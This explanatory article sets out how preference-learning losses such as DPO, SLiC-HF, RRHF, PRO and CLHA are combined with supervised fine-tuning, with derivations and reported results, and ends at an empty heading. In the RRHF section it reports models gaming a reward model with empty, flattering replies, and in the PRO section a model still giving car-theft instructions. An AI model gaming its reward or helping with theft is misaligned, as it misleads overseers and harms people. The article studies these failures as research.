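# Combining a contrastive preference loss with supervised fine-tuning to align language models with human values

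## Supervised fine-tuning, preference pairs and the contrastive loss

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably answer questions helpfully or refuse dangerous requests. Developers teach it these behaviours afterwards, in a stage called post-training, using much smaller sets of examples. Some examples are demonstrations, each consisting of a prompt and a good response that the model learns to imitate. Others are preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt with a better and a worse response, from which the model learns to favour the better one.

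A combined loss trains on both signals at once. A loss is a number that measures how far a model is from what its trainers want, and training adjusts the model's parameters to bring that number down. Here the number is a sum:

combined loss = contrastive term + α × SFT term

The contrastive term compares the two responses in a pair. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) term raises the probability of one target response, usually the better of the two. Papers also call the SFT term the NLL, cross-entropy or imitation term. The SFT weight α, which some papers write as λ or η, scales this term in the combined loss.

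### The probability of a response and the SFT loss

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words such as "learn" and "-ing". Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response y is the product of these, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set out:

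π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Here π is the model, called the "policy" in reinforcement learning, and T is the number of tokens. If a three-token response has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is their product, 0.36. Long responses have tiny probabilities even when they are good. For example, a response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of less than one in a billion. People therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

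The SFT loss for one example is the negative logarithm of the response's probability:

L_SFT = −log π(y | x)

The loss is about 1.02 for the three-token response, and would be zero if the model gave every token a probability of 1. Training lowers the average loss over a dataset. Zeng and colleagues note that this is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, from the demonstrators' distribution of responses to the model's. Minimising the divergence in this direction pushes the model to cover everything the demonstrators wrote, including their weaker answers.

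*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) illustrates a limit of imitation with a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should know about the misconception, but it should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject, as it would if it faithfully imitated the public.

### What one pair can teach

Suppose a user asks for the home address of a named private individual. The chosen response, y_w (w for "winning"), declines for privacy reasons and suggests contacting the person through a mutual acquaintance. The rejected response, y_l, gives the street and house number.

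The SFT loss uses only the refusal. It raises the probability of every token in it, including the stock apology as well as the reason about privacy. The model may then generalise to similar requests. Since probabilities must sum to one, making the refusal more likely reduces the total probability of other responses, but the loss does not specifically penalise the harmful response containing the address.

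A contrastive loss does direct the model to the difference between the two responses, because it contains both and falls when the gap between them widens. But it doesn't indicate why the refusal was preferred. The responses differ in privacy, but also in length, tone and the presence of an apology, and the model can widen the gap through any of these. The label is also only relative. It marks the refusal as better than giving the address, which would be equally true of a rude or rambling refusal. Neither supervised fine-tuning nor the contrastive loss can show from this pair alone where refusing should stop. A model that also refuses to give the address of the town hall is still consistent with the pair, and correcting it takes another pair in which the helpful answer is preferred.

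Zeng and colleagues use a milder example that has the same problem. A student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred answer drafts an apology with a new deadline, and the rejected one tells the student to say they were busy, since professors "have to deal with it". According to the tutorial, the pair expresses politeness and professionalism. But the polite answer is also longer and more formal, so a model could learn length and formality from the pair instead.

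### From comparisons to rewards

To learn from comparisons, one needs a model of how people make them. Nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score, or reward, r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the difference between their scores:

p(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

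Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Adding the same constant to both scores does not change the chance, a property that is useful below.

The model is a simplification, and its weaknesses matter more for values than for something like summary quality. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists two. People's preferences can be cyclic, with A over B, B over C and C over A, when different attributes decide different comparisons. Annotators also differ, and pairwise labels alone are not enough to identify which kinds of annotator produced them. When two groups disagree about a moral question, a single hidden score averages their preferences, and the result may not match anyone's views.

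Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was the established way to use such comparisons before 2023. People compare pairs of responses sampled from a model that has been through SFT and mark the better one in each pair. A second network, the reward model, then learns scores that fit those marks under Bradley–Terry. A reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains the language model to maximize this score minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before preference training. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the language model's responses in the region where the reward model is accurate and stops the language model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

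### Deriving the DPO loss

RLHF requires training several networks and sampling text throughout. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a single loss on the preference pairs can replace both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), became the most widely used contrastive loss.

It begins with the RLHF objective, which is to choose the π that maximises

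expected r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model and β sets the price of drift. The KL term is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses sampled from π. Dividing the whole objective by −β turns it into a minimisation of the average of

log [π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β))]

The denominator is the reference model reweighted by reward. Dividing it by its own sum over all possible responses, Z(x), makes it a proper probability distribution, and the expression then equals a KL divergence plus a constant. A KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions are identical. So the best possible policy is

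π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x), because it runs over every response that the model could write. But the equation also works backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log [π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The last term is the same for both responses, so it cancels. What remains is the reward margin, m:

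m = β × { log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] }

Under Bradley–Terry the chosen response wins with probability σ(m), and the DPO loss is the negative logarithm of that:

L_DPO = −log σ(m)

As an invented example, the reference model might give the refusal in the home-address pair a log-probability of −40 and the address −35, making the address more likely. At the start of training the model equals its reference, so m is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training moves the refusal to −38 and the address to −45, the refusal has gained 2 and the address has lost 10, a difference of 12. With β at 0.1, m is then 1.2 and the loss is 0.26. Final values of −42 and −49 would give the same loss, even though the refusal would be less likely than at the start. This outcome is known as likelihood displacement.

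Each training step raises log π(y_w | x) and lowers log π(y_l | x), with a strength proportional to σ(−m). This factor falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.23 when m reaches 1.2, so the pairs that the model still ranks wrongly dominate the update. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this factor.

The DPO experiments give a first indication of what the contrastive loss adds to SFT. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO's output beat the human-written summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. Further SFT on the chosen summaries alone did not significantly improve the starting model. The researchers still used SFT, however. They had no fine-tuned model to use as a reference in the dialogue experiments, so they made one by running SFT on the chosen responses before applying DPO.

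### What β does

A larger β normally holds the model closer to the reference. Under the formula for the best policy, if one response has a reward one point higher than another, the odds of the first over the second are e^(1/β) times their value in the reference model. This factor is about 7 when β is 0.5 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for the Reddit summaries. Lambert, in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, says that a model with a large β barely moves, while one with a small β can over-optimise.

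A larger β normally keeps the model closer to the reference model, with two qualifications. First, notation varies. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026), for instance, multiplies the KL term by 1/β, so a larger β weakens the constraint. Second, in finite training β constrains the model less than the derivation suggests. According to work by Azar and colleagues, summarised in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), if one response in a pair is always preferred, the model can fit the data perfectly only with an infinite margin, and the loss keeps pushing the margin up whatever the value of β. Preference datasets often hold a single label per pair, so a preference appears certain in the data even where people would disagree. Raheja and Pochhi add that DPO's implicit penalty holds only at the optimal solution and does not constrain the model on the way there.

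### "Contrastive preference learning" as a name

"Contrastive preference learning" can describe any method that learns by contrasting preferred with dispreferred behaviour, but it is also the name of one algorithm. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced CPL for sequences of actions, tested it mainly on robot control, and mentioned language models as a possible future application. Combined losses for language models are a wider family, mostly derived from DPO or older ranking losses.

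CPL differs from DPO in what it assumes people compare when they judge behaviour. RLHF usually assumes that they compare total reward, whereas Hejna and colleagues assume that they compare regret, meaning how far a stretch of behaviour falls short of the best available. For example, if only reaching a goal earns reward, a robot that moves towards the goal but doesn't reach it earns the same total as one that moves away. An observer would still prefer the first robot, which has lower regret. They derive from this assumption a logistic loss much like DPO's, with log-probabilities summed over a sequence of actions. DPO is the special case where the sequences are one step long and start from the same state.

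The main tests were six manipulation tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, with preference labels computed from an expert policy. With dense comparisons, CPL beat the reinforcement learning baselines on five of the six tasks. A smaller experiment with 100 or 500 real human preferences on simulated walking and hopping had mixed results. Later work such as *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) uses the name CPL in this narrow sense.

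### Where the responses come from

Preference pairs are on-policy if the model being trained wrote the responses, and off-policy if the responses came from people, other models or an earlier state of the same model. Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) apply this definition strictly in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, counting samples from the starting model as off-policy as soon as training has changed it. They also stress that the distinction describes the data, not the algorithm. DPO usually trains on a fixed, off-policy dataset, but it can also train on fresh samples from the current model if a person or a program is available to judge them.

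The distinction matters because of coverage, which is how well the responses in a dataset represent those that the trained model may produce. A contrastive loss constrains only the responses it compares. Hejna and colleagues give a toy example with three possible actions, where the data compare only the first two and each is preferred half the time. A policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 gets the same loss as one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, although the second policy mostly takes an action that doesn't appear in the data. In the home-address case, the third action might be a response that withholds the house number but names the street.

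An SFT term breaks this tie. The negative logarithm of 0.5 is 0.69 and that of 0.1 is 2.30, so the policy that stays with the recorded actions now has the lower total loss. Hejna and colleagues tested a variant in their appendix that adds an imitation term to the CPL loss. For their main results, they instead gave the rejected behaviour half weight, because this worked best in their experiments.

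### What "value alignment" means

Papers on these methods often promise alignment with human values, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. *Scopes of Alignment* (2025) repeats an earlier description of "alignment" as an "empty signifier", a word with no fixed meaning. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment, drawn from 576 that cite four founding works of the field. Most of these 94 papers did not define values and used preferences as a proxy for them.

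Value alignment most often means that a model is helpful, honest and harmless. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that harmlessness includes refusing harmful requests as well as not producing harmful content. These three qualities are hard to measure. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), OpenAI's developers of InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, doubted that anyone could measure a model's honesty, so they measured the truth of its statements instead. Three qualities are also few compared with the range of human values, which often span hundreds of distinct dimensions according to *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (2025).

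In a narrower sense, a model's values are the stances it takes on contested questions. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) use this sense in *Value Drifts*. They ask a model 550 questions on 11 topics that call for a judgement, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", rather than a fact, such as the current immigration rate. They collect five responses to each question and use GPT-4o to classify each response as supporting, neutral or opposing. They define the model's value on a topic as the average probability of each stance. This measures only what the model expresses, which is all the method requires.

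A model can change in one of the two senses without changing in the other. The home-address pair concerns harmlessness, and a model that learns from it may refuse many more such requests without changing its answers on immigration or abortion. A model can also shift from neutrality to support on immigration with no change in its harmlessness score.

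## Ranking losses with a supervised term

Combined losses predate DPO. They came out of research on automatic summarisation, where models usually learned by imitating one human-written summary per article. *BRIO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2022) measured a weakness of this training in BART, a model fine-tuned by imitation. For each article, it compared the best and worst of BART's candidate summaries, as scored by ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with the human-written one. BART gave the better candidate the higher probability only 55% of the time.

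BRIO's contrastive term trains the model to rank its candidates by probability in the same order as their ROUGE scores, which raised the figure to 80%. But Liu and colleagues report that a model trained on this term alone could no longer write summaries, and they used it only to choose among summaries that BART had written. The contrastive term gives each summary a single score and doesn't control how the probability is spread over its tokens. An SFT term on the human-written summary controls this token by token. The best balance still heavily favored the contrastive term. With a weight of 100 on that term, equivalent to an α of 0.01, the ROUGE score for single words was 47.8, against 46.0 with equal weights and 44.3 for BART.

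Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, found the SFT term helpful but not essential. Their method, sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), also ranks a fine-tuned model's own candidates by their similarity to a human-written target. On four summarisation datasets, the contrastive term alone raised the average ROUGE score by 3.48% over the fine-tuned model. The gain was 4.06% with an added SFT term and 4.09% with a KL penalty instead. BRIO and SLiC used different models and somewhat different losses, so it is hard to say why BRIO depended on the SFT term so much more. *BRIDO* (2025) still uses BRIO's loss for summaries, but ranks candidates by their similarity to one another to reduce invented content.

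### SLiC-HF: a hinge loss on human preferences

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, replaced similarity to a human-written text with human preference. Their loss for one pair is

L = max(0, δ − log π(y_w | x) + log π(y_l | x)) − α log π(y* | x)

The first term is a hinge loss that decreases linearly as the chosen response's lead over the rejected one grows, and stays at zero once that lead reaches the margin δ. The second is the SFT term, which trains the model to imitate the response y*.

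In the home-address pair, the model starts with log-probabilities of −40 for the refusal and −35 for the address. With δ at 1, the hinge loss is 1 + 40 − 35 = 6. If training moves the refusal to −38 and the address to −45, the sum is 1 + 38 − 45 = −6, so the loss is zero. The loss reaches zero before that, when the refusal becomes e times (about 2.7 times) as probable as the address. From that point the pair adds nothing to the contrastive term, whereas DPO would keep widening the gap.

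Likelihood displacement is still possible, since values of −42 and −49 also give a hinge loss of zero. If the SFT term trains the model to imitate the refusal, then with α at 0.1 it adds 3.8 to the loss in the first case and 4.2 in the second. In SLiC-HF, however, y* can be a different text from y_w, and then the SFT term helps keep the likelihood of y_w from falling only to the extent that the two texts are similar.

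Zhao and colleagues tested the method on Reddit posts and their summaries, a dataset known as TL;DR. They had 117,000 posts with human-written summaries for SFT, and 64,000 human comparisons between summaries. Models from an earlier RLHF project had written the compared summaries, so these pairs were off-policy. The researchers used the comparisons in two ways:

- The direct version trains on the human comparisons as they are.
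- The sample-and-rank version first trains a separate model on the comparisons to predict which of two summaries people would prefer. The fine-tuned model then writes eight summaries of each post, and the ranking model picks winners in a knockout tournament, which yields seven pairs. In a variant, a reward model scores each summary separately instead.

The SFT term trains the model to imitate either the human-written summary or the best of the eight samples. It is meant to keep the model close to its starting point, like the KL penalty in RLHF, but it doesn't require a second copy of the model in memory. The paper sets δ to 1 and gives no value for α.

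The trained model had 770 million parameters. The 11-billion-parameter ranking model then compared its summaries with the human-written ones:

| Training | Average length in words | Win rate against human-written summaries |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 23.6 | 44.96% |
| Further SFT on the summaries people preferred | 31.2 | 51.65% |
| Further SFT on the best of eight samples | 28.3 | 65.43% |
| SLiC-HF, direct | 41.0 | 82.92% |
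| SLiC-HF, samples ranked by the reward model | 38.4 to 38.6 | 82.42% to 83.52% |
| SLiC-HF, samples ranked by the ranking model | 37.5 to 38.0 | 85.51% to 86.21% |

The ranges cover the two choices of SFT target, which made little difference. Imitating the best of eight samples gave a win rate of 65%, and adding the contrastive term, which compares samples from the same fine-tuned model, raised it to 86%. Zhao and colleagues did not run SLiC-HF without its SFT term, so the experiment doesn't show how much that term contributed.

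These win rates are biased toward the sample-and-rank version, because the judge is the same ranking model that selected its training pairs. But human raters confirmed the order. They compared four summaries of each of 100 posts and chose the one from SLiC-HF 73% of the time, the human-written one 13%, and those from SFT and further SFT 5% each. SLiC-HF's average quality rating was 3.82 out of 5, against 3.32 for further SFT.

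Some of this advantage could come from length, since SLiC-HF's summaries were about a third longer than those from further SFT. They still rated higher when Zhao and colleagues compared summaries of similar length. Raters also preferred SLiC-HF to a 6-billion-parameter model trained with PPO in 66% of comparisons, but that lead mostly disappeared after controlling for length.

In the direct version, the summaries also kept getting longer during training and never settled at a stable length, although the contrastive loss fell as expected. The 82.92% in the table comes from a checkpoint that the ranking model selected before the summaries grew too long. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the off-policy data caused the growth, because training on the model's own samples converged reliably. The summaries people preferred were probably longer too, since further SFT on them raised the average length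 from 24 words to 31. A loss on summed log-probabilities may strengthen this tendency, because a long response must overcome its lower total probability to outrank a short one.

### RRHF: several responses and one to imitate

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, dealt with length by using the average log-probability per token:

p_i = log π(y_i | x) / |y_i|

where |y_i| is the number of tokens. Suppose a chosen response has 40 tokens, a rejected one has 25, and the model gives every token a log-probability of −1. The totals are −40 and −25, so SLiC-HF's hinge loss would be 16. The averages are equal, and RRHF treats the responses as tied.

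The training data are lists of responses to each prompt. Yuan and colleagues took prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which people marked the more helpful or less harmful of two replies in a conversation. They added four samples from the starting model to the two recorded replies, and a reward model trained on the same dataset scored all six. The contrastive term is then

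L_rank = Σ max(0, p_i − p_j), over all pairs in which response i has a lower reward than response j

RRHF's ranking term has no margin, so a correctly ordered pair adds nothing to the loss, however small the difference in scores. The SFT term trains the model to imitate the response with the highest reward. RRHF sets α to 1, and Yuan and colleagues report that weighting the ranking term 10 or 100 times more gave worse results. This seems to contradict BRIO, but the two methods' weights aren't directly comparable. As written, RRHF's equations sum the token log-probabilities in the SFT term but average them in the ranking term, so the SFT term is much larger for a long response even when the weights are equal.

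The main experiments used Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned to follow instructions. RRHF raised its average reward from −1.18 to −1.03, the same as PPO. Human raters also showed little preference between the two methods. In 100 comparisons, RRHF won 27, lost 25 and tied 48. Training without the ranking term, which left only imitation of the best response, gave a reward of −1.14. Imitation therefore accounted for about a quarter of the improvement and ranking for the rest. Yuan and colleagues did not test the ranking term without SFT.

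The quality of the responses in the list limits what this loss can achieve. In the experiments that drew samples before training, the trained model's reward came close to the average reward of the best response in each list, so Yuan and colleagues call RRHF a "best-of-n learner". When they trained Alpaca on only the two recorded replies, its reward fell from −1.18 to −1.31. The reward model scored the replies that people had preferred lower than what Alpaca already wrote.

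Fresh samples remove this ceiling but cause a different failure. When Yuan and colleagues had the model in training supply new samples every 32 steps, the average reward jumped to 0.34, but the responses became friendly and empty, full of thanks and offers of further help. The SFT term could not prevent this because its target is whichever response the reward model scores highest, even one that exploits a flaw in the reward model. Adding a KL penalty to the reward restored sensible text, with a reward of −0.86, but the penalty requires a reference model, which RRHF was designed to avoid.

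### PRO: ranking the whole list at once

A pairwise hinge treats every pair in a list as a separate comparison, as *Holistic Utility Preference Learning for Listwise Alignment* (2024) notes. A listwise loss scores the whole order instead. Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, built one, called PRO, that has the same form as the Plackett–Luce model, an extension of Bradley–Terry to more than two options. The model treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best response out of all n, then the best of those remaining, and so on. With the responses numbered from best to worst, the loss is

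L_rank = −Σ log [e^(p_k) / (e^(p_k) + e^(p_(k+1)) + … + e^(p_n))], for k = 1 to n − 1

where p is again the average log-probability per token. For three responses with averages of −0.5, −1 and −2, the exponentials are 0.61, 0.37 and 0.14. The chance of choosing the best response first is 0.61 out of 1.11, or 55%. The chance of then choosing the second over the third is 73%. Their product is 0.40, and its negative logarithm gives a loss of 0.92. Unlike a hinge, this loss is still positive when the order is right, so training continues to spread the responses apart. *LiPO* (2024) later put listwise training into a general form, in which each response carries a numerical label and a list of two is an ordinary preference pair.

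PRO extends this loss with an SFT term on the top response, which Song and colleagues include to keep the text fluent while the model learns the ranking. The term's weight, α, is 0.05 × (n − 1)² for a list of n responses, or 0.05 for pairs and 0.2 for lists of three. PRO also scales each comparison by the gap between the responses' scores from a reward model, so the loss penalizes a slightly worse response less than a much worse one.

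Song and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on HH-RLHF, which has about 161,000 training pairs, and scored the results with a different reward model from the one used in training. On the original pairs, PRO scored 55.4 out of 100, ahead of DPO at 52.8, RRHF at 52.3 and SFT at 48.8. PRO's lead was less consistent on longer lists. With a third response from Alpaca, DPO was slightly ahead of PRO, at 59.3 to 58.7. With a third response from ChatGPT, PRO reached 68.0, but SFT on the best of the three responses reached 63.8, ahead of RRHF. Most of PRO's gain over the 48.8 that SFT scored on the original pairs therefore came from having a better response to imitate. More varied responses also helped. At a list length of four, adding one response from Alpaca and one from Curie, a weaker model, worked better than adding two from Alpaca.

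Song and colleagues compared PRO's responses with the ones that people had preferred in the dataset. GPT-4 favoured PRO by 55% to 41%. The human evaluation was less favourable and almost even, with 22.5% wins, 21.25% losses and 56.25% ties, although the paper describes the human raters as favouring PRO too.

PRO's tests of its own parts give the most direct evidence about the SFT term. The table shows BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference responses, followed by the reward-model score:

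| Training lists | Full PRO | Without the SFT term | Without the SFT term or the scaling by reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 21.54 / 55.35 | 9.85 / 53.25 | 5.14 / 46.17 |
| With a response from Alpaca | 22.11 / 58.72 | 18.29 / 59.71 | 2.05 / 32.33 |
| With a response from ChatGPT | 23.07 / 67.97 | 21.84 / 67.84 | 6.25 / 43.16 |

On the original pairs, removing the SFT term halved the overlap and lowered the reward by only 2 points. On the harmlessness prompts, the reward rose from 63.0 to 67.2, while BLEU fell from 12.1 to 6.9. The drop in BLEU is partly expected, since the SFT term trains the model to reproduce human-preferred wording, which raises BLEU. But the model clearly moved far from that wording, and the reward model's scores changed little.

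Removing the scaling and the SFT term together made both measures collapse, although removing the scaling alone made almost no difference. Song and colleagues explain that both parts keep the loss from penalizing acceptable responses too heavily. The scaling does this by reducing the penalty on near-ties, and the SFT term by giving more weight to the best response. If this is right, the SFT term matters most when the contrastive term does not account for how much worse a rejected response is.

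A later listwise method gave a similar result. In *Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) combined a ranking loss with SFT on the top answer to programming questions. Removing the SFT term lowered PrefHit, their measure of agreement with the community's preferences, from 34.8% to 30.4%, while removing the ranking loss lowered it only to 32.6%. In their separate comparison of older methods on LLaMA2-7B, RRHF scored 33.0%, PRO 30.3%, DPO 25.0% and SLiC 24.6%, barely above SFT at 24.3%. PRO had beaten RRHF on HH-RLHF, so the order of the methods depends on the data and the measure.

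### CLHA: imitating only what scores well

*CLHA* (2024), short for "contrastive learning framework for human alignment", addresses noise in the preference data. Like BRIO, it uses a hinge whose margin grows with the distance between two responses in the ranking. With responses numbered from best to worst, and p standing for the model's log-probability score, the contrastive term is

L_rank = Σ max(0, p_j − p_i + (j − i) × λ), over all pairs with i < j

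Here λ is the margin between neighbours in the ranking. The equation printed in *CLHA* has p_i − p_j instead, which appears to be an error. If the better response scores −0.5, the worse one scores −2, and λ is 0.1, the version above gives a loss of zero because the better response leads by more than λ. The printed version gives 1.6, and training would reduce this loss by making the better response less likely, contrary to the method's stated aim. BRIO's equation has the same signs as the version above. RRHF's has p_i − p_j, but there i is the worse response, so a switch in numbering may explain the apparent error in *CLHA*.

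Rank distance is a crude guide to how large a margin should be, because the second-best response may be almost as good as the best or far behind it. *BRIDO* allows margins based on the difference in score instead. Rank-based margins have no effect on HH-RLHF's original pairs, where the rank distance is always one, so the margin is constant. They may not help with longer lists either. When Zhao, Khalman and colleagues compared losses for summarisation in 2022, a pairwise hinge loss with a fixed margin improved ROUGE by 4.27%, and one with rank-based margins improved it by 3.49%.

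The more distinctive part of CLHA is its SFT term, which trains the model to imitate the chosen response only if a reward model scores that response above zero. For example, if both responses in a pair disclose a home address, an annotator might prefer the politer one. Ordinary SFT would then train the model to disclose addresses politely. If the reward model scored the preferred response at zero or below, CLHA would drop it from the SFT term and use the pair only for ranking.

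However, zero is a questionable cut-off. Only differences between scores matter under Bradley–Terry, so whether a response scores above zero depends partly on an arbitrary offset. Two reward models could agree on every comparison and still let very different shares of the data through. The filter also removes the SFT term for the chosen responses it rejects, so nothing in the loss prevents their probability from falling. This is desirable if the response politely discloses someone's address, but not if it is a good response that the reward model has underrated.

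On HH-RLHF, CLHA outperformed the methods it was compared with on reward-model scores, automatic measures and human judgements. Its baseline scores match those that Song and colleagues published for PRO, but the comparison omits DPO, which was the strongest method after PRO on the original pairs. CLHA's ablation also has no run without the SFT term. The results support the method as a whole, but they don't show whether imitation, or the filter on it, contributed to the improvement.

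### What the ranking losses leave unconstrained

SLiC-HF, RRHF, PRO and CLHA compare the model's own probabilities for the responses, whereas DPO compares how much each response's probability has risen relative to the reference model. A response can be improbable for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as rare names or technical terms. These effects largely cancel out in DPO because the reference model also assigns those words low probability, but a ranking loss has to overcome them. However, the result of a ranking loss is easier to interpret. When SLiC-HF's hinge reaches zero, the chosen response is more probable than the rejected one, which a low DPO loss does not guarantee.

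The SFT term also replaces the reference model as a limit on how far the model drifts in training, but it is a weaker limit. A KL penalty penalizes drift in anything the model is likely to write, while the SFT term penalizes only a fall in the probability of one response per prompt. It affects all other responses, including those not in any ranked list, only indirectly.

Even the chosen response can become less probable during training. *SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) attributes this risk to optimising only the relative margin between the chosen and rejected responses. An SFT term on the chosen response works against this, with a strength that depends on α. In SLiC-HF, however, the SFT term may train the model to imitate a different text.

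These losses also don't constrain which quality of a response the model learns from the ranking. PRO's advantage over other methods was clearest on the harmlessness prompts. Song and colleagues say this is because harmlessness is easier to achieve, since it mostly involves adapting the style of expression and staying polite. If so, a higher harmlessness score may mostly reflect politeness rather than a reduced willingness to help with something dangerous. A remaining failure reported in the paper fits this reading. After fine-tuning, the model still gave instructions to a user who asked how to steal a car, following an earlier turn in which the assistant had already agreed to help.

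## How contrastive training can make the chosen response less likely

DPO can lower its loss while making the chosen response less likely, as long as the rejected response's likelihood falls further. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Cal-DPO* when they trained Zephyr-7b-sft on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. The margin between the chosen and rejected responses kept growing, but the chosen responses ended up less likely than they had been under the reference model.

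Developers most often add an SFT term to prevent this likelihood displacement. The harm from displacement depends on which other responses gain the probability that the chosen and rejected responses lose.

### One pair and a third response

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, illustrate the problem with a model that can give only three responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The dataset holds a single pair, in which a is preferred to b. Because the reference model treats a and b equally, the DPO loss simplifies to

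L = log(1 + (π(b) / π(a))^β)

The loss reaches its minimum of zero when π(b) is zero, whatever positive probability a has. A model that answers a half the time and c, the worst response, the other half therefore has the same loss as one that always answers a. Different probabilities of a can also give the same loss above the minimum. With β at 0.1, the loss is 0.26 when a has probability 0.9 and b has 0.0000055. It is also 0.26 when a has probability 0.09 and b has 0.00000055, which leaves 0.91 for c.

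The RLHF objective from which DPO derives does not allow this. With the true rewards and the same β, its best policy assigns a probability of 99.3% to a and about 0.001% to c. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an earlier version of the example, in which the reference model never produces c. DPO can still end with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 for a, b and c, whereas PPO cannot, because its KL penalty on c would be infinite. That penalty applies to anything the model starts to write, while DPO evaluates only the responses in its training data. When Xu and colleagues trained small networks on eight prompts and eight responses, with preference pairs covering only some of the responses, DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23.

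Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this result in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the model has a separate parameter for each response. A policy then minimises the DPO loss if it gives every rejected response zero probability and every chosen response any probability above zero. The remaining probability can go to responses outside the dataset. A larger β slows the approach to such a policy but doesn't rule it out. Fisch and colleagues point out that real training comes fairly close to these assumptions, because most pairs have only one label and models have far more parameters than there are pairs.

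These results show only where training could end. In the three-response example, ordinary gradient descent would find the good solution if the model had one adjustable score per response and converted the scores to probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. The total cancels out of the DPO loss, so each training step raises a's score, lowers b's by the same amount and leaves c's unchanged. The probability of a therefore rises towards 1 and that of c falls. The chosen response can lose probability only if training on one response also changes the scores of others. This happens in a language model because all responses depend on the same parameters.

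### Gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out when this interaction makes the chosen response fall. Let g_w be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, meaning the direction in which a change of parameters raises it fastest, and let g_l be the same for the rejected response. A small DPO step then has approximately these effects:

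change in log π(y_w | x) ≈ C × (‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l)

change in log π(y_l | x) ≈ C × (g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖²)

C is a positive number that combines the learning rate, β and the weight σ(−m). The inner product g_w · g_l is large when the same parameter changes would raise both responses. It appears in both lines, so neither response can move independently of the other, an effect that Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement. Three invented cases show the possible outcomes, with changes in units of C:

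| ‖g_w‖² | ‖g_l‖² | g_w · g_l | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 2 | +2 | −7 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 |

In every row, the margin grows and the loss falls. But in the second row the chosen response becomes less likely, and in the third the rejected response becomes more likely, which would be worse if that response contained someone's home address. Both patterns occur in practice. On the TL;DR summaries, the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses mostly rose together in Mistral 7B and fell together in Llama-3 8B. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected response often had the larger gradient, which makes a joint fall more likely.

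The inner product tends to be large because a response's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, and two answers to the same question usually share many words. In simplified models, Yuan and colleagues show that the inner product grows with the number of shared tokens, while individual tokens can have small or negative inner products even when the total is large. They therefore suggest leaving some tokens out of the comparison, or normalising the two gradients before combining them.

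### The squeezing effect

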